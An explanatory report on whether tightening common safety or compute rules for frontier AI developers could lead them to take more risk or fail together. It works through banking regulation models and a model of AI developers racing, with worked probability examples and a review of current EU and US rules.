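# Do Stricter Safety Rules for Frontier AI Make Developers Take the Same Risks?

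## The question and the terms it needs

A few companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments have begun to regulate these *frontier developers* by asking them for tests, safeguards, published safety plans and reports of serious incidents. One reason to regulate them as a group is *shared systemic risk*, which is the risk of harm that spreads beyond the developer that caused it and depends on what all developers do together. If that risk grows, a regulator may want to raise the requirements for all of them. This report examines the claim that a stricter common rule might instead lead developers to take more risk at the same time, or to make the same choices, so that they fail together. Banking economists first raised this worry about rules for banks, and no published study appears to have tested it directly on AI developers.

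*Tightening* means raising an existing requirement or adding a new one, and it matters which kind of requirement the regulator tightens. A *safety requirement* is a rule on testing, safeguards, audits or the resources a developer devotes to safety. A *compute requirement* is a rule that limits the computing power a developer may use to train or develop models, or that applies once the developer uses more than a given amount. Either kind is *binding*, in the economist's sense, only if it makes a firm act differently from how it would otherwise have chosen to act. A compulsory law binds nobody if every firm was already doing what it requires, and the firms then have little to react to.

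### Parallel risk-taking and correlated failure

The claim conflates two things. *Parallel risk-taking* means that all developers raise their risk at the same time, whether or not their failures are linked. *Correlated failure* means that failures coincide more often than they would if they were independent. Either can happen without the other. Two developers could both grow more reckless in unconnected ways, or both become safer but come to depend on the same flawed safeguard.

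In the writing on AI, the closest idea to correlated failure comes from Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. They distinguish "single-model" risk, where a fault in one model spreads through the hundreds of applications built on it, from "multi-model" risk, where several models fail in sync because, for example, they have similar training data or architectures. Under the claim tested here, regulation is another possible cause of synchronized failure.

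A small example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose that two developers, A and B, each have a 10% chance of a serious failure over some period, and that the failures are independent. Both fail with probability 0.10 × 0.10 = 1%. For any two events,

P(at least one) = P(A) + P(B) − P(both),

because adding the two separate chances counts the double failure twice. So at least one developer fails with probability 10% + 10% − 1% = 19%.

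Now suppose a regulator tightens a safety requirement, which lowers each developer's chance of failure to 6%. Both developers meet the requirement with the same safeguard, and now whenever one fails, the other does too. The probability that both fail is 6%, and the probability that at least one fails is 6% + 6% − 6% = 6%.

| | Before tightening | After, failures coincide | After, if still independent |
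|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer fails | 10% | 6% | 6% |
| Both fail | 1% | 6% | 0.36% |
| At least one fails | 19% | 6% | 11.64% |

Each developer's chance of failure has fallen from 10% to 6%, and the chance that at least one fails has fallen by more than two thirds, but the chance that both fail has risen sixfold. A supervisor who inspected the developers one at a time would see only the first of these changes.

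Whether the stricter rule helped depends on how much worse a double failure is than a single one. A single failure causes 1 unit of harm, and a double failure causes K units in total. Before the tightening, exactly one developer failed with probability 18% and both failed with probability 1%, so the expected harm was 0.18 + 0.01K. Afterwards it is 0.06K, which is higher than before if K exceeds 3.6. Expected harm falls from 0.20 to 0.12 if K is 2, but rises from 0.28 to 0.60 if K is 10.

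Complete coincidence is an extreme assumption, but a much weaker correlation can also undo part of the gain. If each developer's risk is 6%, a correlation of about 0.11 between the two failures brings the chance of a double failure back to the original 1%.

The identity also shows that if P(A) and P(B) stay fixed, more correlation between the failures raises P(both) and lowers P(at least one) by the same amount. This increases the total risk where a surviving developer could contain or replace the failed one. If A has to withdraw its model after a security breach, for example, hospitals and software firms can move to B's, and B's systems may help find and patch the holes that A's left open. But correlation lowers the total risk where one failure is enough for catastrophe, for instance if a single developer's loss of control over a system could not be reversed, because the second failure then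 adds no further harm (K = 1). In that case, variety among developers increases the risk if it makes their failures less correlated.

Parallel risk-taking has no such ambiguity. If each developer's chance of failure rises from 10% to 15% and their failures remain independent, the chance that both fail rises from 1% to 2.25% and the chance that at least one fails rises from 19% to 27.75%.

The two meanings also need different evidence. To find parallel risk-taking, a researcher has to compare each firm's risk with what it would have been without the stricter rules, since a race between developers could raise every firm's risk even if the rules hadn't changed. To find correlated failure, the researcher has to test whether firms fail together more often than they would by chance, given their separate failure rates. That is very hard to test with only a handful of frontier developers and few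 serious failures.

### Four routes from a stricter rule

*Offsetting* means responding to a limit on one kind of risk by taking more of another kind that the rule doesn't limit. For example, a developer that must run longer tests before each public release might give untested models more freedom inside the company. If all developers do this, the result is *parallel risk-taking*. How much a developer can offset depends on what the rule covers. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the EU's AI Act may cover models that a company never releases, which would leave developers less room for this kind of offsetting in Europe.

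*Convergence* means that developers' choices become more alike because one rule judges them all by the same measure. If a regulator used one set of tests for dangerous capabilities, developers would tune their safeguards to those tests and could end up sharing whatever weakness the tests missed. More specific rules should cause more convergence. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) compared specific rules ("follow this evaluation protocol") with high-level principles ("systems should be safe and secure"). They argued that specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking. They recommended starting mostly with principles and thought regulation should become more rule-based over time. If regulators follow that path, developers will have less room to differ as the rules become more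 specific.

A *shared compliance supplier* is an auditor, tester, tool or test set that many firms use to meet a rule. Three developers might hire the same outside evaluator and all release models with a flaw that its tests do not cover. This can happen even if the models differ in architecture, training data and safety methods, because the same evaluator looked for problems in the same places. Stricter rules contribute by increasing demand for outside checks faster than new suppliers can appear.

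*Joint leniency* is the expectation that a regulator will be gentler if many firms fail or breach a rule together. A developer that is late with a required audit might release its model anyway, because it expects its rivals to be late too and doubts that the regulator would take every leading model off the market. Joint leniency gives each developer a reason to want its trouble to coincide with everyone else's, whereas the correlation that comes from convergence and shared suppliers is an unwanted by-product. Joint leniency can therefore produce both parallel risk-taking and correlated failure.

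### What the current rules require

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under the consolidated text of July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model is presumed to have the "high impact capabilities" that put it in this class once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, a computer's basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. The threshold is a compute requirement only in the sense that it triggers the extra duties, and a developer that takes them on may train with as much computing power as it likes.

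artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out those safety duties. A provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks at the level of the Union, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The article sets no numerical limit on risk, but two provisions could lead providers to converge. Evaluations must follow "standardised protocols and tools", and a provider that complies with a European harmonised standard is presumed to meet its duties to the extent that the standard covers them. Until such a standard exists, providers may rely on a code of practice. Those that don't must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means, which leaves some room for providers to differ.

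Commitment 8 of the Code of Practice also requires providers to give the people responsible for systemic risk appropriate staff, money, information and computing power, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). This is a safety requirement even though it mentions computing power, because the resources are for managing risk and the commitment sets no limit on training.

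Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models before release, restricting access to them and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Later in August, the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Some covered security, independent external evaluations and monitoring of models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

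The Act uses "systemic risk" differently from the shared systemic risk defined above, tying it to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models and to harm that can spread across the value chain. Hacker and colleagues object that a definition based on the capabilities of single models contradicts decades of research in finance, which focuses on how institutions interact. They add that a compute threshold may miss smaller systems embedded deep in critical infrastructure. The first objection matters here because a provider could carefully assess its own model without considering whether its rivals' models would fail at the same time.

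In the United States, the compulsory rules come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), developers must publish a framework describing how they govern and reduce risk, be more open about how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and report certain safety incidents. The California Legislature's bill analysis (2025) adds that the incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and that the law protects employees who report violations. A duty to publish a safety plan does more to limit what a developer can hide than how much risk the plan allows. New York and Illinois also have frontier-AI laws, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January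 2027.

At the end of November, no federal statute overrode the state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would cover developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. The version introduced in July would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). On 19 November Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, set out a revision that would preserve more protective state laws. A single national rule would hold all developers to the same measure. A federal floor would let states experiment with other measures, but developers may converge just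 as much by building to the strictest state's rule.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes it as an agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says it is one page long. The signatories agree to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of oversight. All of this is safety work, and the Accord sets no limit on compute. Kumari's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor and no single testing method. The companies have said they will meet regularly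 to establish standards and best practices, so a shared measure, and perhaps a shared set of evaluators, could still emerge.

None of the EU's duties, California's duties or the Accord's commitments tighten automatically when risk builds up across the sector. The closest provision is the EU's compute threshold, which the Commission can change by delegated act (a legal measure that it adopts under powers granted in the Act). The law ties such changes to advances in the state of the art, such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the aim is to keep singling out the most advanced models. That could mean raising the threshold as the largest training runs grow, or lowering it as developers learn to get the same capability from less compute. The Commission's overview page, *General-purpose AI obligations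 under the AI Act*, describes the threshold as under review, and the consolidated text of July 2026 still sets it at 10^25.

The EU's evaluation duty becomes stricter without new legislation because the tests must reflect the state of the art, but this depends on advances in testing technique, not on how many developers are taking risks. The Union's one large change of timetable so far was also unrelated to measured risk. An amending regulation of July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment and credit scoring, but left the duties for general-purpose models on schedule. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the regulation's recitals attribute the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

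## Banking models of how a safety rule changes correlation

A bank funds its loans and investments partly with borrowed money, such as deposits, and partly with its shareholders' money, called capital. A *capital requirement* sets the minimum capital a bank must hold for the risk it takes, so that shareholders bear the first losses. It is banking's closest equivalent to a safety requirement, and economists disagree about how it affects the chance that banks fail together. Some find that it can make banks more alike or reward them for taking correlated risks. Others find that it reduces the risks that make many banks fail at once. Both groups rely on theoretical models, which can show how an effect could arise but not how often it does.

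Acharya (2009), in *A Theory of Systemic Risk and Design of Prudential Bank Regulation*, traced banks' incentive to take correlated risks to two features of banking. One is limited liability, which means shareholders can lose no more than they invested. The other is that one bank's failure harms the surviving banks.

Suppose each of two banks fails with probability 10%. A bank earns 10 if both survive, but only 8 if it survives alone, say because frightened lenders charge it more. If the failures are independent, it survives alone 9% of the time, which costs it 0.09 × 2 = 0.18 on average. If it copies the other bank's investments, it never survives alone and avoids this loss. Its own chance of failure is still 10%, and its shareholders lose no more if both banks fail than if it fails alone.

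A rule based only on each bank's own risk does not reduce this incentive, and Acharya concluded that such rules can even strengthen it. Acharya proposed regulating each bank according to both its own risk and the risk it shares with other banks.

### Two banks under one limit

Zhou (2010), in *Why the micro-prudential regulation fails?*, reached a similar conclusion with a simpler model that a reader can check by hand. It has two banks, two risky projects whose returns are independent, and a safe asset that pays nothing. Project 2 has both the higher expected return and the higher variance. Each bank puts a share w₁ of its money in project 1 and w₂ in project 2 to maximise

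w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ − (λ/2)(w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂²),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the projects' expected returns, σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances, and λ is the bank's aversion to risk. The banks face the same projects but have different values of λ.

Without a rule, Zhou assumes, both banks invest everything in the projects, so w₁ + w₂ = 1. A bank moves money from project 1 to project 2 until the extra return, μ₂ − μ₁, only just makes up for the extra penalty, λ(w₂σ₂² − w₁σ₁²). Setting the two equal gives

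w₂ = [σ₁² + (μ₂ − μ₁)/λ] / (σ₁² + σ₂²).

The smaller λ is, the more the bank puts in the risky project. Banks with different appetites for risk therefore hold different mixes.

Now the regulator limits each bank's *value-at-risk*, which is the loss that its portfolio exceeds only with some small probability, such as 1%. In practice a bank could meet a capital requirement by raising more capital, but Zhou treats capital as fixed in the short run because raising it during a crisis is very hard or expensive. The banks can therefore comply only by changing what they hold. Zhou also assumes the limit is too tight for a bank to keep all its money in the projects, whatever mix of projects it chooses.

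A bank that has to leave some money in the safe asset faces a simpler problem. It controls its total risk by how much it leaves there, so it should invest the rest in whichever mix earns the most per unit of risk. A little more money in a project raises the expected return in proportion to μ and the risk in proportion to wσ². In the best mix this trade is equally good for both projects:

μ₁/(w₁σ₁²) = μ₂/(w₂σ₂²), so w₁/w₂ = (μ₁/σ₁²)/(μ₂/σ₂²).

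Risk aversion has dropped out, so both banks choose the same ratio.

For example, suppose the expected returns are 1 and 2 and the variances are 1 and 4, with returns measured in percent. A bold bank has λ = 0.3 and a cautious bank has λ = 1.4. The limit allows each bank at most a 1% chance of losing more than 0.5%.

| | Bold bank | Cautious bank |
|---|---|---|
| No rule: project 1 / project 2 / safe asset | 13% / 87% / 0% | 66% / 34% / 0% |
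| No rule: variance of return | 3.02 | 0.90 |
| Limit: project 1 / project 2 / safe asset | 39% / 19% / 42% | 39% / 19% / 42% |
| Limit: variance of return | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Without the rule, the covariance of the two banks' returns is 0.133 × 0.657 × 1 + 0.867 × 0.343 × 4 = 1.28. Dividing this by the product of the returns' standard deviations, 1.65, gives a correlation of 0.77. Under the rule, both banks hold twice as much of project 1 as of project 2, so the correlation is 1. Nearly all of the change comes from the bold bank, which held 6.5 times as much of project 2 as of project 1 without the rule. The cautious bank's ratio of project 1 to project 2 was already about 1.9 to 1.

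If the regulator tightens the limit again, both banks move more money into the safe asset but keep the ratio at 2 to 1. In this model, tightening a limit that already binds both banks therefore makes each bank even safer without adding correlation.

### When safer banks fail together more often

The rule has made each bank safer and the two banks more alike, so the chance that both fail could rise or fall. To find out which, Zhou switched to *heavy-tailed* returns, for which extreme losses are far more common than under the bell curve. A portfolio's worst losses then nearly always come from a crash in one project rather than moderate losses in both.

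To carry the example over, suppose the chance that a project loses more than t percent is about 1/t² for project 1 and 4/t² for project 2. Zhou's formulas then give the same unregulated holdings as before. Each bank's capital is 10% of its investments, so a bank fails when it loses more than 10%. The limit is now a loss that each bank may exceed with a probability of at most 5%.

| Limit | Bold bank fails | Cautious bank fails | Both fail | At least one fails |
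|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.02% | 0.90% | 0.49% | 3.44% |
| 5% | 1.25% | 0.90% | 0.72% | 1.43% |
| 4.25% | 0.90% | 0.90% | 0.90% | 0.90% |
| 3.5% | 0.61% | 0.61% | 0.61% | 0.61% |
| 2% | 0.20% | 0.20% | 0.20% | 0.20% |

As the limit tightens, the chance that both banks fail nearly doubles before it starts to decline, and it drops below its original level only once the limit is stricter than about 3.1%. The chance rises at first because the bold bank puts more into project 1. Without a rule, it has so little there that the project would have to lose 75% to sink it, so a crash in project 1 usually sinks only the cautious bank. Under the 4.25% limit, the bold bank has copied the cautious one, and a 15% loss in project 1 would sink both.

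The 5% and 4.25% limits are looser than Zhou's assumption allows, since a bank can meet them while staying fully invested. But in these examples, joint failures become more likely while the limit binds only the bold bank, and less likely once it binds both. Zhou similarly argues that raising a time-varying requirement to the level where it starts to bind may increase systemic risk, while raising it further reduces the risk.

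Under the 4.25% limit, expected harm exceeds the unregulated level only if a double failure is more than about seven times as harmful as a single one.

Zhou also shows that the rule is certain to make a double failure less likely if the banks' capital ratios differ by more than their holdings do. The bold bank holds 0.20 times as much of project 1 as the cautious bank and 2.53 times as much of project 2, so the rule lowers joint risk if the bold bank's capital ratio is less than 0.20 times or more than 2.53 times the cautious bank's. Above 2.53 times, for instance, any crash that makes the bold bank fail also makes the cautious one fail. The chance of a double failure then equals the bold bank's chance of failure, which the rule reduces.

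Banks with equal capital ratios never meet this condition if their appetites for risk differ, so a uniform minimum ratio does not remove the danger. The dangerous range is narrower when the banks are more alike to begin with, so the rule can do the most harm in a sector that starts out highly varied. A supervisor would need to know every bank's holdings and capital to tell whether the sector meets the condition.

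Zhou argues that the same drawback affects any uniform rule, but the proof covers only the case where both banks have the same two projects and agree on their returns and risks. If the banks had different projects or different estimates, each would move to its own best mix and the correlation would stay below 1. A bank that could raise capital would not have to change its holdings.

Banks can also become dangerously alike without any rule causing it. A bank lowers its own chance of failure by spreading its money over more assets, but if every bank spreads it in the same way, they all fail in the same crashes. Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011) called this the regulator's dilemma in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*.

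When losses are heavy-tailed, banks that diversify in the same way can become much more likely to fail together. Suppose each of two assets has a 1/t² chance of losing more than t percent, and a bank fails if it loses more than 10 percent. If each bank holds a different asset, each fails with probability 1% and both fail with probability 0.01%. If both banks split their money equally between the assets, each fails only 0.5% of the time, but they always fail together. The chance of a double failure is therefore 50 times higher, and expected harm is higher if a double failure is more than about four times as bad as a single one. Beale and colleagues suggested that regulators could encourage banks to diversify in different ways. By the same reasoning, any rule that requires everyone to use the same safety method, even a good one, could make simultaneous failures more likely.

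### A requirement that eases in bad times

In Zhou's model, the limit is the same in good times and bad. A *countercyclical requirement* instead tightens when risk builds up across the sector and loosens when conditions worsen or the build-up ends. Horváth and Wagner (2013), in *The Disturbing Interaction between Countercyclical Capital Requirements and Systemic Risk*, found that such a requirement gives banks a new reason to correlate their risks.

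Their model also has two banks. Bank B invests in a common project, and bank A chooses between that project and one of its own with the same odds. Each project pays an interim return, which adds to its bank's capital. The regulator wants bankers to have enough of their own money at stake that they work hard, but demanding capital is more costly when returns have been poor. It therefore imposes the full capital requirement when the common project has done well and drops it when that project has done badly. It cannot observe the return on A's own project, so it cannot adjust the requirement to A's circumstances.

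Suppose the interim return is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The full requirement is 1.2, and the regulator drops it if the common project returns less than 0.5.

- If A is in the common project, the requirement applies only when A has earned more than 0.5. A has then earned 0.75 on average and has to add 0.45 of its own money.
- If A is in its own project, its return has nothing to do with whether the requirement applies. When it does apply, A has earned 0.5 on average and has to add 0.7.

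The requirement applies half the time, so the expected top-up is 0.225 in the common project and 0.35 in A's own. The rule insures A only against bad luck that it shares with B. The worst case for A is to do badly while the sector does well, because it must then meet the full requirement when it can least afford to. A therefore joins the common project. If that project fails with probability 10%, the chance that both banks fail rises from 1% to 10%. A ignores most of the cost, which falls on businesses that can't get funding when both banks have failed.

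In this model, the incentive to correlate comes entirely from the easing of the requirement. If the requirement stayed at 1.2, A would expect to add 0.7 in either project and would have no reason to prefer the common one. The same is true of any constant requirement, however strict.

Horváth and Wagner found that banks correlate under any degree of countercyclicality. That result is too strong because it depends on A's two projects being equally good. If A's own project were somewhat better, the requirement would have to vary more before A switched to the common project. Correlation also isn't always harmful in the model. When both banks are in the common project, a single rule suits them both, and this benefit outweighs the extra joint failures if those failures do little damage to the economy.

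A better policy, if the regulator can carry it out, is to charge for correlation directly, for example by setting higher capital requirements for banks that are more correlated with others. When banks are less correlated, they fail together less often and the sector's total capital is steadier, so the regulator has less need to ease the requirement in bad times. Correlation is difficult to measure, though, and because the regulator in the rest of the model cannot see which project A has chosen, a direct charge would need a good proxy for that choice. Horváth and Wagner point to existing measures of how much each bank contributes to losses across the system.

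In a version of the model where the regulator can't commit to a rule before the banks choose, the only equilibrium is for both banks to choose the common project. Once they have, the regulator's best response in bad times is to ease. The banks expect this, so they stay in the common project.

### Joint leniency

Banks have a similar reason to take correlated risks if they expect regulators to be lenient when they fail together. *Too many to fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007) examines why a regulator finds it hard to keep a promise not to rescue banks. Healthy banks can buy a single failed bank, but if all the banks fail, nobody is left to buy them, and the regulator prefers to bail them out despite its promise. Banks that expect this invest in the same assets so that any failures happen together.

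Farhi and Tirole's *Collective moral hazard, maturity mismatch, and systemic bailouts* (2012) applies the idea to how banks fund themselves. If banks expect help when market conditions hurt all of them at once, each has a reason to leave itself more exposed to those conditions.

As Horváth and Wagner point out, the banks' choices in both of these models are strategic complements, meaning a choice pays better the more other banks make it. A bank would get no rescue if it alone were reckless, so it prefers to be prudent unless the others are reckless, in which case it wants to join them. A sector could therefore settle into either a prudent or a reckless pattern under the same rules. In Horváth and Wagner's own model, by contrast, the common project is cheaper for A whatever the other bank does.

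In these models, banks have an incentive to fail together because of what they expect the authorities to do in a crisis, not because of how strict the requirement was beforehand. The models therefore don't show that tightening a requirement causes correlation, though they imply that a strict one may fail to prevent it if banks don't believe the regulator would enforce it against all of them at once.

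### The reward for surviving when others fail

Martinez-Miera and Suarez (2014), in *Banks' Endogenous Systemic Risk Taking*, reached the opposite conclusion about capital requirements. In their model, banks choose between two kinds of loans, and neither the regulator nor depositors can tell which kind a bank has chosen. Ordinary loans default at a rate of 3% every year. *Systemic* loans default at a rate of only 1.8% in a normal year, but each year there is a 3% chance of a common shock that makes all of them default. Their average default rate is 0.97 × 1.8% + 0.03 × 100%, or about 4.7%, so they are worse overall than ordinary loans. Limited liability still makes them attractive, because a bank's owners keep the extra profit in normal years and lose only their capital in a shock.

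The value of still having capital after a crisis discourages banks from making systemic loans. New capital comes only from bankers' accumulated earnings and wages, so lost capital can't be replaced quickly. When the shock wipes out the banks that made systemic loans, credit becomes scarce and the surviving banks can charge much more for it. Martinez-Miera and Suarez call this the last bank standing effect.

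With a 7% capital requirement, systemic banks earn an average return on equity of 18.7% in normal years, compared with 10.2% for ordinary banks. Given a 3% chance of a shock, a banker would be indifferent between the two if surviving capital were worth about two and a half times as much after a shock as it would have been without one. In the simulation, a shock after a long calm raises the value of capital by 164%, or to about 2.6 times its earlier level, which is close to that. Banks' choices are strategic substitutes rather than complements, because the more banks make systemic loans, the fewer survive a shock and the more the survivors' capital is worth. Some banks therefore always find it worthwhile to avoid systemic loans.

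A higher capital requirement discourages systemic risk-taking in two ways. Bank owners have more of their own money at stake, so they gain less from gambling with other people's money. Capital also becomes scarcer, so having some left after a crisis is worth more. When Martinez-Miera and Suarez raised the requirement from 7% to 14% in their model, the average share of bank capital behind systemic loans fell from 71% to 25%. Bank credit also fell by about 21% and GDP by 8.5% on average, though they estimated that overall welfare was higher.

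In *A macroeconomic model of banks' systemic risk taking*, Abad, Martinez-Miera and Suarez (2024) rebuilt Martinez-Miera and Suarez's earlier model and fitted it to the United States around the crisis of 2008–2009. When they raised the capital requirement from 8% to 15%, the share of bank equity exposed to the common shock fell from about 75% to 48%. Average bank credit also fell by about a fifth, so the amount of exposed lending roughly halved. The total output lost over the four years from a shock fell from 23.9% to 13.3%. They put the best requirement at 15%. Above 27%, no bank took the systemic gamble, but the harm from lost credit outweighed the benefit of the extra safety.

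Higher requirements still reduced systemic risk-taking when Abad and colleagues removed deposit insurance, one of their model's main assumptions. Deposit insurance lets banks gamble without paying more for deposits.

The later paper reworks the earlier one, so the two are not independent evidence. Neither measured how many real banks were exposed to a common shock. Abad and colleagues set some of the model's values, including the gains from gambling, so that its crises would resemble the American crisis. The 75% and 48% figures follow from those choices, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

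The 2014 model's result on cyclical easing matches Horváth and Wagner's. In the model, bankers who expect a lower requirement after a crisis also expect surviving capital to be less scarce, so they take more systemic risk beforehand. This can cancel some or all of the benefit of easing. Abad and colleagues still found some easing worthwhile, but the best amount depended on the normal requirement. The best cut in a crisis was 2.4 percentage points when the normal requirement was 15%, but only 0.8 points when it was 8%.

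### Why the models disagree

Much of the disagreement is about what happens to a bank that stays healthy while the others fail. In Acharya's model their failure hurts it, while in the models of Martinez-Miera, Suarez and Abad it makes a large profit. A real bank could face both frightened lenders and grateful customers, so the balance between the two effects matters. A bailout reduces the advantage that survivors have over the owners of failed banks. According to the 2014 paper, the reward for surviving works best if those owners lose as much of their stake as possible. Abad and colleagues leave discretionary bailouts out of their model, so a capital requirement could have much less effect than their figures suggest if banks expect to be rescued.

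The models also differ in the choice that the rule pushes banks toward. In Abad and colleagues' model, a prudent bank has no exposure to the common shock, so it does no harm if every bank is prudent, because nothing in the model can then make them all fail together. In Zhou's model, only the safe asset offers that protection. The mix that every bank moves to can itself crash while all of them hold it. Whether convergence is dangerous depends on whether the approved choice has a hidden weakness, and in both models that is an assumption.

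The two papers differ less on the effect of a strict, constant requirement than their conclusions suggest. In Zhou's model, a tight enough limit makes double failures rarer, even though the banks' holdings are perfectly correlated. Double failures become more common at intermediate limits, which force the boldest banks to copy the others but still leave them all with a lot of risk. Abad and colleagues could not have found this increase, because the banks in their model have no separate risky projects to give up.

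## Models of AI developers under safety and speed rules

In the banking models, a rule changes which assets banks hold. Models of AI developers instead cover the choice between building more capable AI quickly and making it safe, so they are more relevant to offsetting than to convergence. A developer that has become safer because of a rule may decide that it is now safe enough to go faster.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) modeled how developers' speed changes when all of them have to do more safety work. The model has three developers in a *takeoff*, the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer puts 5% of its computing power into safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between serving customers and capability research, which makes models stronger. Faster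 research ends the takeoff sooner but leaves less time to build up safety knowledge before the most dangerous capabilities arrive. A catastrophe at any developer destroys what all three stood to gain.

### What a month's delay costs a developer

Developer n wants to maximise

e^(−[H(x₁) + … + H(x_N)]/N) × e^(−rT(xₙ)) × (Πpₙ + B).

The first factor is the chance that no catastrophe happens. N is the number of developers, and xₙ is developer n's research share. H is the *cumulative hazard*, the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole takeoff. For example, a rate of 1% a month for a year gives H = 0.12, which means an 11% chance of catastrophe.

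The second factor discounts the payoff for delay, where T is the number of months the developer takes to finish and r is its monthly discount rate. The last factor is what the developer can expect to get if it survives, which is the value of its business, B, plus the prize for commercial leadership, Π, multiplied by its chance of winning that prize, pₙ.

That chance depends on who finishes first. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ, so a higher κ means a larger advantage from finishing early. Gan sets κ at 0.075. At that value, a developer that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one in three if all three are level.

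Now suppose one developer considers finishing a month later. Let V be the cumulative hazard that would disappear if every developer took an extra month. Only one of the N developers is slowing down, so the hazard falls by V/N. Against this, the developer loses r from waiting and κ(N−1)π/N from worse odds of winning, where π = Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain. It stops slowing down when the benefit equals the cost:

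V/N = r + κ(N−1)π/N, so V = Nr + κ(N−1)π.

With three developers, a discount rate of 0.25% a month and a π of one half, the right-hand side is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. A racing developer therefore accepts another month of delay only if delaying every developer by a month would cut the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083.

A common rule that slows all three developers only has to satisfy V = r, or 0.25% a month, because the calculation includes all of the hazard saved and no developer loses ground to a rival. Of the eight-point difference, 0.5 points arise because each developer ignores two thirds of the hazard its speed adds, and the other 7.5 arise because the developers compete for the prize.

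### A common limit on speed

Gan's common rule is a compute requirement that limits the share of computing power each developer may use for capability research. Gan calculates the limit that would maximize the developers' joint profits, without counting any losses to the rest of the world.

| | Research share | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
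| Best common limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Best common limit that adds at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Research can continue even at a share of 0.06% because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. By month 69, each developer has nearly 3,000 times as much as it started with, and safety knowledge has been accumulating for more than five years.

The limit helps only if developers learn from safety research, because slower development also means spending longer with models that are already dangerous. If they learned nothing, delay would only add risk, and even the common rule would not slow them down.

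Restraint by one developer reduces the risk much less than a common limit does. If one developer cuts its research to 0.06% and the others are free to respond, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction under the common limit. The other two cut their research only from 50% to 35%. They cut it because each now has just one serious competitor to take the prize from.

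When three developers are level in a race and one slows down slightly, the other two also slow down if the prize is worth more than three times B, but speed up if it is worth less. In Gan's main case, the prize is worth exactly three times B. A limit that covers only some developers, such as those in one country, could therefore make the others speed up.

Reducing the reward for speed could also help. If a head start counted for half as much (κ/2), racing developers would put 8% of their compute into research and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%, close to the result of the 12-month limit. If the prize did not depend on speed at all, the chance would be 12%.

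Gan also finds that developers would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability findings immediately, because none could get ahead and each would bear the full hazard its research added. Real releases don't meet this condition because they come late, leave some research private and reach foreign rivals.

### A stricter safety requirement

The result closest to the question comes from leaving speed free and raising the share of compute that every developer must spend on safety.

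| Safety share | Research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if research had stayed at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | about 65% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | about 46% |

Gan reports the first three columns. The last column comes from putting the higher safety shares into Gan's equations while holding research at 50%.

All three developers speed up when the requirement tightens, which is parallel risk-taking by offsetting. At a 25% safety share, the safety work alone would have cut the chance of catastrophe by about 29 percentage points, but the extra speed reduces that benefit by nearly 8 points, or about a quarter. The stricter requirement still leaves everyone much safer than before.

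The developers would have sped up more, but safety and research already use all their compute. With a common speed limit in addition to the 25% safety share, the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1%.

When developers know more about safety, another month's delay removes less hazard, but the reward for arriving early stays the same, so they speed up. They also sped up, to 95% research, when Gan made safety research a quarter less productive, because they then learned too little from a month's delay to justify waiting. The chance of catastrophe rose to 89%, which shows that developers aren't simply aiming for a constant level of risk.

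The 2016 race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, as Gan describes it, shows how the value of being first can weaken developers' incentive to be safe. Offsetting is the reverse effect, in which greater safety leads developers to move faster.

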